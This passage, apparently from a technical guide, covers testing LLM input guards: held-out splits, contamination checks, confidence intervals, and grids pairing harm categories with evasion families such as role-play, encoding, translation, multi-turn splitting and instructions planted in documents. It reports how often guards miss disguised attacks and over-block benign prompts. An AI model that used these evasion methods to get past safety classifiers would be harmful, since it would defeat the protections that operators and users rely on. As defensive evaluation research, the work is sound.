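| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
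| Instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell by 26.5 points. The two datasets in this category, AdvBench and HarmBench, produce very similar activations in the model, so training on one had helped the probe detect prompts from the other. The probe's 90.8% recall on AdvBench in the LODO test depended heavily on having HarmBench in the training data.

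The probe's results on jailbreaks barely changed when the jailbreak datasets were left out of training. It may recognise jailbreaks from more general features, or it could still have trained on some, because the collection also contains mixed datasets that include jailbreaks, and these probably stayed in training. Removing the datasets named after a category may not remove all of its prompts, so a developer who wants to leave out a category has to label individual prompts.

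The dataset can matter as much as the category. When each dataset was left out of training in turn, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, though both consist of harmful requests. A test that leaves out a category and reports only its average would hide this 48-point difference. A developer with enough data would do better to run both tests, one leaving out categories and the other leaving out datasets.

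### New red-teamers and later attacks

Red-teamers often spend hours refining a promising approach, so one person's attempts resemble each other even when no two share a seed. Cunningham and colleagues allowed for this by comparing their probes on about 7,000 exchanges, all from red-teamers whose work was not used in training.

The held-out test shows whether a classifier depends on particular attackers' habits. It doesn't test new subjects, because all 7,000 exchanges were attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the same field that the training data covered. The test is also static, because nobody rewrote the exchanges after seeing what a new classifier blocked.

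Attackers also learn from one another, so people who work at the same time may favour the same methods. Testing on later attacks avoids this problem. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tracked a detector for general-purpose jailbreaks, which are wordings that work for many different requests. Without updates, its recall fell from 99.8% to 94.5% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the share of attacks it missed rose more than 25-fold, from 0.2% to 5.5%. The data contain only single-message jailbreaks, and attacks spread over several messages may change at a different pace.

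To run a test like this, the developer has to record when each prompt was written and when the training data ends. If the guard is built on a language model, that model's training data may also contain published jailbreaks, so the cutoff should be the date when the guard's training data ends or the date when the underlying model's ends, whichever is later.

### New prompts for a finished guard

Someone who downloads a guard cannot retrain it with one of its training datasets left out, and may not know which datasets its developers used. The remaining option is to write new prompts and compare the guard's results on these and on public prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this for ten guards, using 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones.

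Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate guard overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, while IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B dropped only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young takes the gaps as a sign of overfitting to public benchmarks, or possibly of training on them, and argues that guards should be judged mainly by how well they generalise.

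The accuracies are not comparable, however, because about 93% of the new prompts are attacks (135 of 145), compared with about 62% of the public ones (800 of 1,300). A program with no training that let every prompt through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of 31.6 points.

Recall removes this effect. Young does not report it separately for the two sets, but it follows within narrow limits from the published tables. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the accuracies imply 49 correct answers on the new prompts. Up to ten of these could be benign prompts that it rightly passed, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new attacks. It caught 767 attacks in total, which leaves 718 to 728 of the 800 public ones. The same arithmetic gives the recall figures below for the other guards. (The paper's list of sources adds up to 100 prompts too many. The counts used here come from its error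 table, which matches the stated total.)

| Guard | Reported gap in accuracy | Recall, public | Recall, new | Gap in recall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% | 53 to 62 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 38.6 | 48–49% | 22–30% | 18 to 27 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% | 0 to 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% | −6 to 3 |
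| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% | −4 to 5 |

The mix of prompts doesn't explain Qwen3Guard-8B's gap, but it explains nearly all of Llama Guard 3 8B's. Llama Guard missed almost four in five attacks on both sets. It did better on the public set mainly because it passes nearly everything and a larger share of that set's prompts are benign.

A small gap is not a strong reason to choose a guard either, because a guard that flagged prompts at random would also have one. Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B may suit a deployment likely to face new attacks, but it caught about half the attacks on each set and handled only 65.7% of benign prompts correctly. In 11.1% of cases, it also answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it.

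Young's error rates by category also compare attacks with attacks. They are averages across the guards.

| Category | Prompts | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| New: borderline requests | 10 | 87.8% |
| New: corporate framing | 28 | 87.3% |
| New: social engineering | 10 | 82.2% |
| New: scenarios with several steps | 10 | 81.1% |
| New: research framing | 47 | 73.8% |
| Public: jailbreaks collected online | 401 | 45.9% |
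| Public: a second jailbreak collection | 299 | 45.0% |
| Public: JailbreakBench requests, by category | 100 | 7.8–24.4% |

The paper's headline error rate for corporate framing is 96.8%. This is higher than the share of prompts the guard missed, presumably because it also counts replies that the parser could not read as a verdict.

The guards did worse on the new prompts, but this doesn't show that they were trained on the public ones. The new prompts could be harder, since their purpose is disguised by a plausible reason, while the purpose of JailbreakBench prompts is open. Some of the new prompts may not count as attacks under a guard's own policy. One of the borderline requests asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and letting such a prompt through counts as a miss in the error table. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but the companies that wrote the guards' policies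 might label the prompts differently.

Young acknowledges that the gap could have causes other than contamination, and that an author who writes attacks may favour styles they expect to succeed. The sample is also small, so the margin of error is about eight points on the 145 new prompts and much larger in a category of ten. A fairer comparison would pair each public prompt with a new one that makes a similar request in a similar style. If the guard still did much worse on the new prompts, familiarity with the public ones would be the most likely cause.

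### Checking the training data for overlap

Developers can search their own training data for the test prompts. Jaccard similarity works badly here, because a short attack may sit inside a much longer training example. If a 30-word prompt appears whole in a 300-word text, the two have a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.09 when compared by three-word sequences. Containment handles this case better:

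C(x, d) = |S(x) ∩ S(d)| / |S(x)|

where S(x) is the set of word sequences in test prompt x and S(d) is the set in training text d. The embedded prompt has a containment of 1.

Oblakov and colleagues used this measure to scan 736,803 texts in their training corpus against the prompts of nearly every test they reported. They first checked that the scan worked by planting test prompts in the corpus. These had a containment of 1, and copies with a fifth of the text cut off still had at least 0.70. The scan then found considerable overlap, even though the team had already tried to remove it for some of the tests.

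| Test set | Overlap with training | Effect of removing overlapping prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injections | 27.1% | Recall changes by less than 0.001 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 falls from 0.823 to 0.809 at the strictest setting |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Recall falls from 0.806 to 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 changes by at most 0.017 |

The small effect on the Russian set offers little reassurance, because the guard missed only four of 4,417 attacks there, a recall of 0.999, and removing prompts could hardly have changed that. The repository behind this test also supplied training data, so the prompts left after the removal still come from a source used in training. The cleaned test therefore resembles a split that groups near-duplicates, which is a much weaker check than leaving the whole dataset out of training. Oblakov and colleagues warn against reading the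 0.999 as an independent estimate.

The 27.1% is a minimum because the scan finds only matching words. The team also tested on an English version of the same attacks, for which the scan found 0.07% overlap. The scan misses translated or heavily disguised copies, so they go unnoticed unless someone has recorded which seed each came from.

The guard's recall was 0.88 on the English version. Memorised Russian prompts may not explain the whole difference, because Qwen3Guard-0.6B, a guard of the same size from another developer, also did better in Russian, with a recall of 0.894 against 0.73 in English. The effect of the overlap is still unknown.

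### Development sets and a reserved set

Even a set with no overlap can give inflated results if developers use it to make decisions. Oblakov and colleagues accepted or rejected changes to their guard partly by its scores on three test sets, and did not record how often they consulted them. They call these development sets and say that the results may be optimistic. (Repeated use of a test set matters most when developers compare versions of a guard.)

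Before development began, they put aside a fourth set of 156 Russian conversations, each with a user message that tries to attack the system and an assistant's reply. They ran the finished guard on this set once and changed nothing afterwards. In the same run, they scored the development sets again and got the same results as before, so a software change can't explain any difference between those results and the fourth set's.

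On the reserved set, the guard caught 142 of the 156 attacks, a recall of 0.910 (95% interval 0.855 to 0.946). This is lower than the 0.999 on the overlapping set, but the two sets contain different attacks. The reserved set is mostly jailbreaks, and the guard missed 12 of those 120. It caught all 22 prompt injections, the kind of attack that makes up the overlapping set. A guard with a true recall of 90% would catch all 22 about one time in ten, so this result cannot confirm or refute the 0.999. The guard's recall was higher on the reserved set than on the two development sets the team used for comparison, where it was 0.886 and 0.794.

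The guard can also classify assistants' replies, and it unexpectedly flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies in the reserved set, a false positive rate of 0.563. On the development sets, the rate had been 0.043 and 0.193. Many of the reserved replies continue a role-play that the attacker began but give away nothing harmful, and the development sets apparently contained few replies like these. The sample is small, but the whole interval, from 0.448 to 0.673, is far above both earlier rates.

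These false alarms concern replies. The set contains no benign user messages, so it could not have revealed the same fault on the input side. It may also share material with the training data. The team removed matches when it built the corpus but left the set out of the later scan, and the same removal procedure had left 21.3% of Aegis 2.0 still overlapping with the training data. A reserved set needs benign prompts and an overlap audit, like any other test set.

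Cunningham and colleagues separated their red-teamers carefully but then used the test exchanges to tune part of the system. They combined the logits of two classifiers as

z = α z₁ + (1 − α) z₂

and chose α for each pair so that the fewest attacks succeeded on the same exchanges they used to report the result. This favours the combinations over the single classifiers, which had no α to adjust. The advantage is probably small, since it comes from one number fitted to thousands of exchanges, and for the best pair equal weights did almost as well. They could have avoided it by dividing the unused red-teamers into two groups, choosing α on the work of one and reporting results on the work of the other.

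## Choosing the attack prompts: harm categories, evasion families and numbers

A held-out test measures recall only on the attacks it contains. If none of them are in Spanish or hidden in documents, a guard can score 99% and still let through every attack of either kind. The tester therefore has to decide which kinds of attack to include, and how many of each, preferably before seeing how the guard handles any of them.

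Suppose a bank runs an assistant that answers customers in English and Spanish and reads the documents they upload. The bank wants to know whether the assistant's input guard works.

### Describing the attacker

The tester starts with a threat model, a short written description of who might attack the system, what they want, what they know and how their text reaches the model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, begins its five-step procedure by asking developers to state what their safeguards must achieve. The bank's requirement would need to be more specific than "stop misuse" to be testable. For example, the guard might have to flag at least 90% of requests for help with fraud from customers who can type or upload files and don't know which guard the bank uses.

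*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrow threat model of this kind. The benchmark measures how often language models give harmful replies under attack rather than a guard's recall, but much of its planning also applies to testing a guard. The attacker can send one text prompt and read the reply, but cannot see the model's weights, the operator's standing instructions or any safety classifier, and cannot adjust the attack over several messages. Images, tools and agents are out of scope. Readers can tell from this description which attacks the results do not cover.

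A threat model for a guard should also cover what an attacker can learn about the guard. Someone who knows that the bank uses a public guard can download it and test prompts on it, and the bank will see none of the failed attempts. An attacker can also tell from an immediate refusal that the guard flagged the prompt. A fixed set of prompts can't represent someone who uses this feedback, so testers also need live red-team campaigns.

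Attackers differ in skill too. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the general safety benchmark from MLCommons, divides its prompts between two kinds of user. A naive user asks for something harmful outright, and a knowledgeable one adds a misleading context. Neither refines an attack in response to the system's replies, as an expert would. The bank might expect many naive users and very few experts, but one expert could do more damage than all the other users together.

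Finally, the tester lists the channels through which text reaches the main model (here the chat box, earlier messages and uploaded files) and checks that the guard receives the text from each one. If a channel bypasses the guard, the bank has to change the application before that channel is worth testing.

### Harm categories

The categories should come from the policy the guard is supposed to enforce. Published lists can help find harms that the policy omits. The AILuminate list has twelve hazards. Five can lead to physical harm: indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas, violent crime, suicide and self-harm, sex-related crime, and the sexual exploitation of children. Five cause other kinds of harm: nonviolent crime, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy and of intellectual property. The last two, specialised advice and sexual content, are harmful only in some contexts. Llama Guard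 3 has fourteen categories, adding elections and the abuse of tools that run code.

Ghosh and colleagues wrote their definitions for judging a model's reply, which an input guard never sees. For violent crimes, a reply may describe the crimes but may not enable, encourage or endorse them. A tester can turn this into a rule for prompts by asking whether the user wants a reply that the definition prohibits. Other definitions are harder to convert. A reply with financial, medical, legal or electoral advice breaks the standard if it lacks a disclaimer, but asking whether to refinance a mortgage is harmless, and a guard that flagged the question would be useless to a bank. Defamation is also difficult because it depends on whether the reply makes a false claim about a living person.

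General lists can also be too coarse. Fraud and money laundering both fall under nonviolent crimes, but the bank may have separate rules for them. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead built the risk categories in *POLY-GUARD* from more than 150 real policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law and education. They used a language model to extract over 1,000 rules and group them into more than 400 categories. Other models then wrote prompts that break a particular rule and harmless prompts on the same topic.

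The choice of policy can greatly change how well a guard scores. Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of the unsafe examples in the cybersecurity domain and 3.4% of those based on the GDPR, the European data-protection law. The low figure may be partly due to Meta training the guard on a different list of harms, but an operator who has to comply with the GDPR still needs to know about this gap.

The bank can follow the same steps by hand. It takes each policy rule, writes down what a prompt that breaks it would ask for, and groups similar rules. Each additional category needs its own prompts, which is a reason to merge categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reduces the twelve AILuminate hazards to seven categories so that each keeps enough training examples. For a tester, it is better to label prompts with narrow categories and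 merge them only when reporting results, because splitting a merged category later means relabelling its prompts.

Evasion techniques don't belong in the list of harm categories, though published lists often include them. For example, *CircleGuardBench*, a benchmark from a company that sells its own guard, includes jailbreaking and creative writing on illicit themes among its seventeen categories.

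### Evasion families

Six families cover most of what the bank's attackers could try. Each tests something different in the guard.

| Evasion family | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Plain request | Whether the guard recognises the harm at all |
| Role-play or framing | Whether it judges the request or the story and stated purpose around it |
| Altered spelling or encoding | Whether it still recognises text that looks unlike its training data |
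| Another language | Whether what it learned in one language carries over to others |
| Splitting over several turns | Whether it reads the conversation as a whole or each message separately |
| Instructions inside a document | Whether it checks text the user did not write, and can tell an order from ordinary content |

Without a list like this, testers tend to collect well-known attacks. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that widely publicised styles dominate test sets, while encodings and small changes of wording may be under-represented. Their taxonomy assigns each prompt to exactly one class, based on its main attack mechanism. This rule loses some detail, since a prompt can combine role-play with odd spelling, but two testers who follow it should get the same counts.

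That taxonomy leaves out conversations and planted instructions, so the last two rows of the table need other sources. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, for example, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) used a red-teaming challenge to collect 1,364 Italian conversations in which the hostile intent emerges gradually. They labelled the conversations by technique.

The attack prompts should be in the languages used in the deployment. You can't tell from a guard's documentation whether it works in a given language. Chinese is not among the eight languages that *Llama Guard* lists for version 3, yet *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured nearly the same F1 for Llama Guard 3 8B in English (73.1) and Chinese (73.3). Llama Guard 4 scored 69.1 in English but 57.4 in Chinese, and the other seventeen guards in the comparison all did at least slightly better in Chinese. The English and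 Chinese prompts were different, so small differences in score mean little.

### The grid

Each harm has to be tested with each disguise because a disguise can matter much more for one harm than for another. In tests by Maple and colleagues, eight language models gave harmful replies to 1.6% of plain requests about violent crime and 16.7% of disguised ones. For sexual content, the rates were 20.3% for plain requests and 17.7% for disguised ones. The models refused nearly every plain request about violent crime, so there were far more refusals that a disguise could undo.

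The bank's grid might look like this, with the planned number of prompts in each cell.

| | Plain | Role-play or framing | Altered spelling | Spanish | Several turns | In a document | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 200 |
| Money laundering | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | – | 175 |
| Other customers' data | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 225 |
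| Self-harm | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | – | 150 |
| Weapons and violence | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | – | – | 100 |
| Total | 230 | 205 | 120 | 120 | 100 | 75 | 850 |

The bank chooses the number of prompts in each cell based on its threat model. A planted instruction to reveal another customer's data could seriously harm someone who never used the assistant, so that cell gets 50 prompts. The bank doesn't expect anyone to plant a request about self-harm in a document, so it leaves that cell empty and reports it as untested.

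The priorities also depend on what the main model can do. In the MLCommons tests, role-play and templates produced harmful replies 35.7% of the time, while encodings and other changes to the text's surface did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may have failed to decode the prompt. If the bank's model can't read an encoded request, little harm results when the guard lets it through. That could change as soon as the bank upgrades the model, so the cell should still have some prompts.

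The tester can fill the grid by writing each disguised prompt from a plain one already in the set. The harmful aim then stays the same, so a difference in recall between the plain and disguised columns comes from the disguise. Somebody has to check that each rewritten prompt still makes the original request, because otherwise gibberish that the guard lets through would count as a miss. Maple and colleagues discard and replace attack prompts with an invalid or incomplete transformation.

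The team chose its plain requests in two stages. From about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts, it kept those that drew a harmful reply from at least two of twelve models, ranked them by how many models replied safely, and retained the top 75 in each hazard category. Two reviewers then picked 24 per category, favouring short, direct requests with a clear aim. These requests are good raw material for disguises but, as the team acknowledges, they are not a random sample of each hazard. Screening prompts by the verdicts of the guard under test would be worse, because keeping only the prompts the guard misses would force its recall to zero, and keeping only those it catches would force its recall to 100%.

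### Sources of attack prompts

No single source will fill the grid well.

| Source | Realism | Cost | Variety | Risk of overlap with training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public sets | Mixed | Very low | Many topics, but a few styles recur | High |
| Real logs | Highest | High: someone has to find the attacks and protect users' privacy | Limited to what users have tried so far | Low, unless developers train on the same logs |
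| Automated generation | Often lower | Low per prompt | Many wordings, but with one generator's habits | Moderate, if the training data came from a similar generator |
| Human writers | Good, if they know the users | High | Grows with the number of writers | Low, while the prompts stay private |

Public sets are the obvious place to start, but developers may have trained on them, as Oblakov and colleagues found when they scanned their own data. In an extreme case, *GuardNet* (2026) reports that the detector protectai-v2 scores an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation. Another explanation is at least as plausible, because the JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests and protectai-v2, a prompt-injection detector, may not be designed to flag them. A public set therefore also has to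 match the threat model for its results to be useful.

Real logs are the best evidence of what attackers do, but the way testers search them can bias the result. If the bank collects attacks by reading the prompts that its guard flagged, the guard will have 100% recall on the collection. A random sample avoids this, but if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, reviewers have to read about 100,000 to find 100. A second, unrelated detector can narrow the search, but attacks that it also misses will be left out.

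Automated generation fills large grids quickly. Kang and colleagues built a set of more than 100,000 safe and unsafe examples, using models with little or no safety training to write the unsafe ones. The generator must not be related to the system under test. Maple and colleagues discovered after their run that one of the eight models they tested, a Qwen model, had also written the prompts for one attack, so its score may look worse than it should. They estimate that the effect was too small to change the model's grade, and plan to check for such overlaps before future runs. The same problem arises when a guard was built from the language model that generates the test prompts.

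Human writers cost the most and need managing. For AILuminate, MLCommons invited six organisations to submit full proposals, hired three, and required novel prompts spread evenly over hazards and the two kinds of user. The suppliers could write variants of a new seed prompt if they weren't essentially the same. Fifteen volunteers then checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism. The bank could do something similar on a small scale with its fraud investigators, who know what real fraudsters ask for.

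### How many prompts a category needs

If a guard catches nine of ten attacks, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall on attacks of that kind could be much lower. A confidence interval shows the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval suits rates like this:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where p is the measured recall, n is the number of attack prompts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 √( p(1 − p)/n ), would put the upper limit for nine out of ten at 109%. It relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Most single categories are smaller than that.

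| Attack prompts | 95% interval if the guard catches 90% | Highest plausible miss rate if it misses none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60–98% | 26% |
| 50 | 79–96% | 6% |
| 100 | 83–94% | 3% |
| 300 | 86–93% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 88–92% | 0.3% |

The last column covers the case where the guard catches everything. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses none of n independent prompts is (1 − m)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when m is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For ten prompts the rule gives a miss rate of 30%, slightly above the exact 26%, and for 50 or more it is close enough. So a guard that misses 3% of such attacks could still get a perfect score on 100 prompts.

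The number of prompts needed depends on the requirement in the threat model. The bank wants at least 90% recall on fraud. If the guard catches 95 of 100 prompts, the confidence interval extends down to 89%, so its true recall could still be below the requirement. If it catches 190 of 200, the lower limit is 91%. If the guard's true recall is barely above 90%, the bank would need thousands of prompts to confirm that it meets the requirement.

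Published benchmarks vary widely in the number of prompts per category. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts per hazard in its official set and another 1,000 per hazard in a practice set for developers. For the baseline of its first jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons used 1,200 prompts over twelve categories, an average of 100 each. The current version of that benchmark has 24 seeds per hazard. A guard that caught all 24 could still miss about 12% of attacks in that category.

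Dividing the prompts by attack strategy as well as harm category leaves even fewer in each group. Wu and colleagues have about 1,140 unsafe prompts across nine risk categories, ten attack strategies and two languages. That makes 180 combinations, with about six prompts each on average. They drew 1% of the available attacks from each pairing of category and language. This ensures that every pairing appears, but rare pairings stay rare, and the number of prompts using each strategy is left to chance.

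The bank can use small cells if it looks only for large failures in them. If the guard catches ten of 20 prompts in a cell, the confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 30% to 70%, which is enough to show that something is wrong. The bank can then write more prompts for that cell. For finer judgements, it has to use the totals for a whole category or family.

### Why variants count for less

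All of these intervals assume that the prompts are independent. Variants of one seed are not, because a guard that fails to recognise one wording of a request is more likely to fail on the next. The standard correction is the design effect of the survey statistician Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models. With equal numbers of variants per seed, it gives

effective number = n / ( 1 + ρ(k − 1) )

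where n is the total number of prompts, k is the number of variants per seed and ρ is the correlation between the guard's verdicts on two variants of the same seed. With 20 seeds, ten variants each and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. The 200 prompts carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. At 90% measured recall, the interval is then 76–96%, while a tester who counted all 200 would report 85–93%.

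A correlation (ρ) of 0.5 has a strong effect. If the guard misses 10% of attacks overall and has missed one variant of a seed, the chance that it misses another variant of that seed is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%. A tester can estimate ρ by running this calculation backwards on the results of a small pilot test.

With 20 seeds and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of prompts can't exceed 40, however many variants the tester writes. With the same correlation, 200 prompts written as two variants of each of 100 seeds have an effective number of 133. New seeds are therefore a better use of the budget than new disguises for old ones, unless the aim is to compare disguises.

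The bank's grid has this trade-off. If 50 fraud seeds each appear in four of the six columns, the bank can compare disguises on the same requests. But if results for prompts from the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 fraud prompts provide only as much information as 80 independent prompts. The interval at 90% recall then widens to 81–95%, which is too wide to support the bank's requirement.

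Maple and colleagues say they withheld each model's results by hazard partly because a small set of seeds was used repeatedly. The same caution applies to the published averages. The 1.6% rate for plain requests about violent crime means three harmful replies out of 192, and those 192 replies came from eight models responding to the same 24 requests.

Translations are also variants. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats one question in several languages as a single cluster and recommends clustered standard errors, which measure the correlation within clusters from the results. A cluster counts as one observation if all its verdicts agree, and every prompt counts in full if the verdicts are uncorrelated. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes the calculation. The calculation becomes unreliable with few clusters, and GYROval cites a common minimum of about 50, so a category with 20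 seeds has too few.

Testers who draw from a large public set can mostly avoid getting several versions of the same request by sampling only a small fraction of the set. S-Eval, from which Wu and colleagues took their attacks, applies ten strategies to each request. They drew only 1% of its prompts, so about nine in ten prompts in their sample are the only version of their request.

Prompts that share a wrapper are correlated too, even if every request is different. A hundred role-play prompts built on one wrapper show how the guard handles that wrapper, but very little about how it handles role-play in general. MLCommons (2026) recommends using several variants of each mechanism and documenting the rule for choosing them. Its benchmark still relied on a single attack for content framing and deception, one of its eight categories. The automatic judge could not handle that attack, so the category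 had no result.

### The record for each prompt

All of these corrections require the tester to know where each prompt came from, so every prompt needs a record with at least seven fields.

| Field | What it contains | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | An identifier shared by all variants and translations | Splitting by seed and correcting the intervals |
| Harm category | The finest category in the operator's policy | Recall for each category, merged or not |
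| Evasion family | The main disguise and the wrapper used | Recall for each family, and a count of wrappers |
| Language | The language of the prompt and of its original | Separating the effects of translation and disguise |
| Source | The dataset, log, generator or writer | Checks for overlap and for one author's habits |
| Date | When someone wrote or collected the prompt | Tests on attacks later than the training data |
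| Label | Attack or benign, and under which version of the policy | Relabelling when the policy changes |

This information is much easier to collect while people are writing the prompts than to reconstruct afterwards. For AILuminate, MLCommons contractually required its suppliers to state the intended kind of user, the original language, and whether a language model had written or translated any part of the prompt. For prompts made from a seed, suppliers also had to provide the template and explain it.

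Some of the attacks in the finished file work, so access to it needs to be restricted. Maple and colleagues publish their method and average results but share the prompts, templates and code only with authorised reviewers, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly to stop developers from training on the test.

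## Choosing the benign prompts and settling the labels

A file that contains only attacks shows how many attacks a guard misses, but not how many harmless users it blocks. Every flag on such a file is correct, so any guard that flags at least one prompt has 100% precision, and a guard that flags everything also has 100% recall.

F1 doesn't help, because when precision is fixed at 100% it depends only on recall. Oblakov and colleagues' guard had a recall of 0.910 on their 156 held-out attacks, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.910 / (1 + 0.910) = 0.953.

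A guard that flags almost every prompt can get the highest F1 score, even on a test that includes benign prompts. Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 guards on XSafety, a public benchmark with both harmful and benign prompts. Three guards that flagged at least 97.5% of the benign prompts got F1 scores between 71.7 and 96.0 out of 100. Among the 31 guards that flagged fewer than 95%, the best score was 67.5.

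Precision also depends on how many benign prompts the tester adds. The Mozilla.ai post *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* describes a test on BIPIA, a collection of instructions planted in emails and tables. BIPIA has no benign examples, so the team added 11,248 benign prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard. Deepset's detector caught nearly every attack. Its precision was 0.64 on the 11,250 email attacks and 0.78 on the 22,550 table attacks. Precision was higher on tables only because there were twice as many attacks. Both figures imply roughly 6,300 false alarms, or 56% of the same benign prompts.

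The added prompts also came from a different source than the attacks, which were embedded in emails and tables. The test therefore can't show whether a detector would flag an ordinary email. Fomin's results on the Enron collection suggest that some detectors would.

### Three samples of benign prompts

The bank needs three separate samples, because a guard can do well on one and badly on another.

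| Sample | Example at the bank | What the false positive rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | A customer asks when a transfer will arrive | How many users the guard will block on a normal day |
| Topic-matched look-alikes | A customer asks how money launderers recruit students | Whether the guard can tell harmful from harmless requests on one subject |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | A customer asks how to kill a standing order | Whether single words set the guard off |

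Ordinary traffic in the test should be a random sample of what users type. Before launch, a public collection of conversations has to stand in for it. Young took most of his benign prompts from one called OpenAssistant. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard he tested, wrongly flagged 8.8% of the benign prompts. At a bank with 10,000 conversations a day, that would mean about 880 mistakes a day.

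The benign sample has to be large because the tolerable false positive rate is low. By the rule of three, a guard that flags none of 500 benign prompts could still have a false positive rate of 0.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign prompts with no false positives.

Real traffic also contains some attacks. If one message in 1,000 is an attack and the guard flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, up to half of its flags are correct. Somebody has to label the messages before the bank can count flags as false alarms. (The same applies to shadow deployment, in which a new guard scores live traffic without blocking anything.)

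Benign prompts that resemble harmful ones test a harder distinction. Oblakov and colleagues paired each harmful topic in one of their Russian test sets with a harmless one from the same field, such as drugs with pharmacology, or fascism with the history of fascism. Each of the 17 pairs has 110 harmful and 110 benign requests. Their guard flagged none of the benign requests paired with drugs or self-harm, but 15.5% of those paired with discrimination and 24.5% of those paired with weapons. It flagged only 1.6% of 4,234 undisguised benign requests in another of their Russian sets.

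With 110 benign weapons prompts, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 17% to 33%, so the guard does over-block in this category, though the exact rate is uncertain. The F1 for weapons is still 0.882, because the guard caught 98.2% of the harmful requests. The bank should write benign look-alikes for every harm category in its grid, or it won't know which subjects its guard over-blocks.

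Some benign prompts should have the same odd spelling or style as the attacks, since real customers also write this way, for example when they leave caps lock on. If only the attacks in a test have odd spelling, a guard that flags all odd spelling gets high recall with no added false positives. Oblakov and colleagues applied eight changes of spelling or style to 450 benign requests. Their guard flagged 5.3% of the originals, 17.3% of the versions in capital letters and 26.2% of the versions typed in the wrong keyboard layout.

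The three rates should stay separate. Suppose the bank's guard flags 15 of 3,000 ordinary messages (0.5%), 50 of 500 look-alikes (10%) and 15 of 300 prompts with suspicious words (5%). The pooled rate is 2.1%, which matches none of the three and would change if the bank wrote more look-alikes.

### Benchmarks for over-blocking

Several public datasets consist of harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. NotInject uses words that are common in prompt injections and groups its prompts by how many of these words they contain. Lek and colleagues ran eight guards on it, and their percentages imply that each group has 113 prompts.

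| Guard | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.77% (2 prompts) | 5.31% (6) | 10.62% (12) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% (1) | 3.54% (4) |
| WildGuard | 0.88% (1) | 0.88% (1) | 2.65% (3) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% (3) |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% (2) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% (1) |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

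Granite's rise from two false alarms to twelve is probably not due to chance. For the other guards, the differences are only a few prompts. ShieldGemma's perfect result is less impressive because the two versions Young tested caught fewer than half of his attacks. The guards in this table mainly detect harmful content, so the vocabulary of prompt injection is unlikely to trigger them. A dedicated injection detector might raise many more false alarms.

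The best-known set is *XSTest* (2023), which has 250 safe prompts of ten types, written by hand, and 200 unsafe prompts that differ slightly from safe ones. It was built for chatbots, and the paper attributes false refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning that a model reacts too strongly to certain words. One of the safe prompts asks how not to bomb a test at school, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) uses it as an example.

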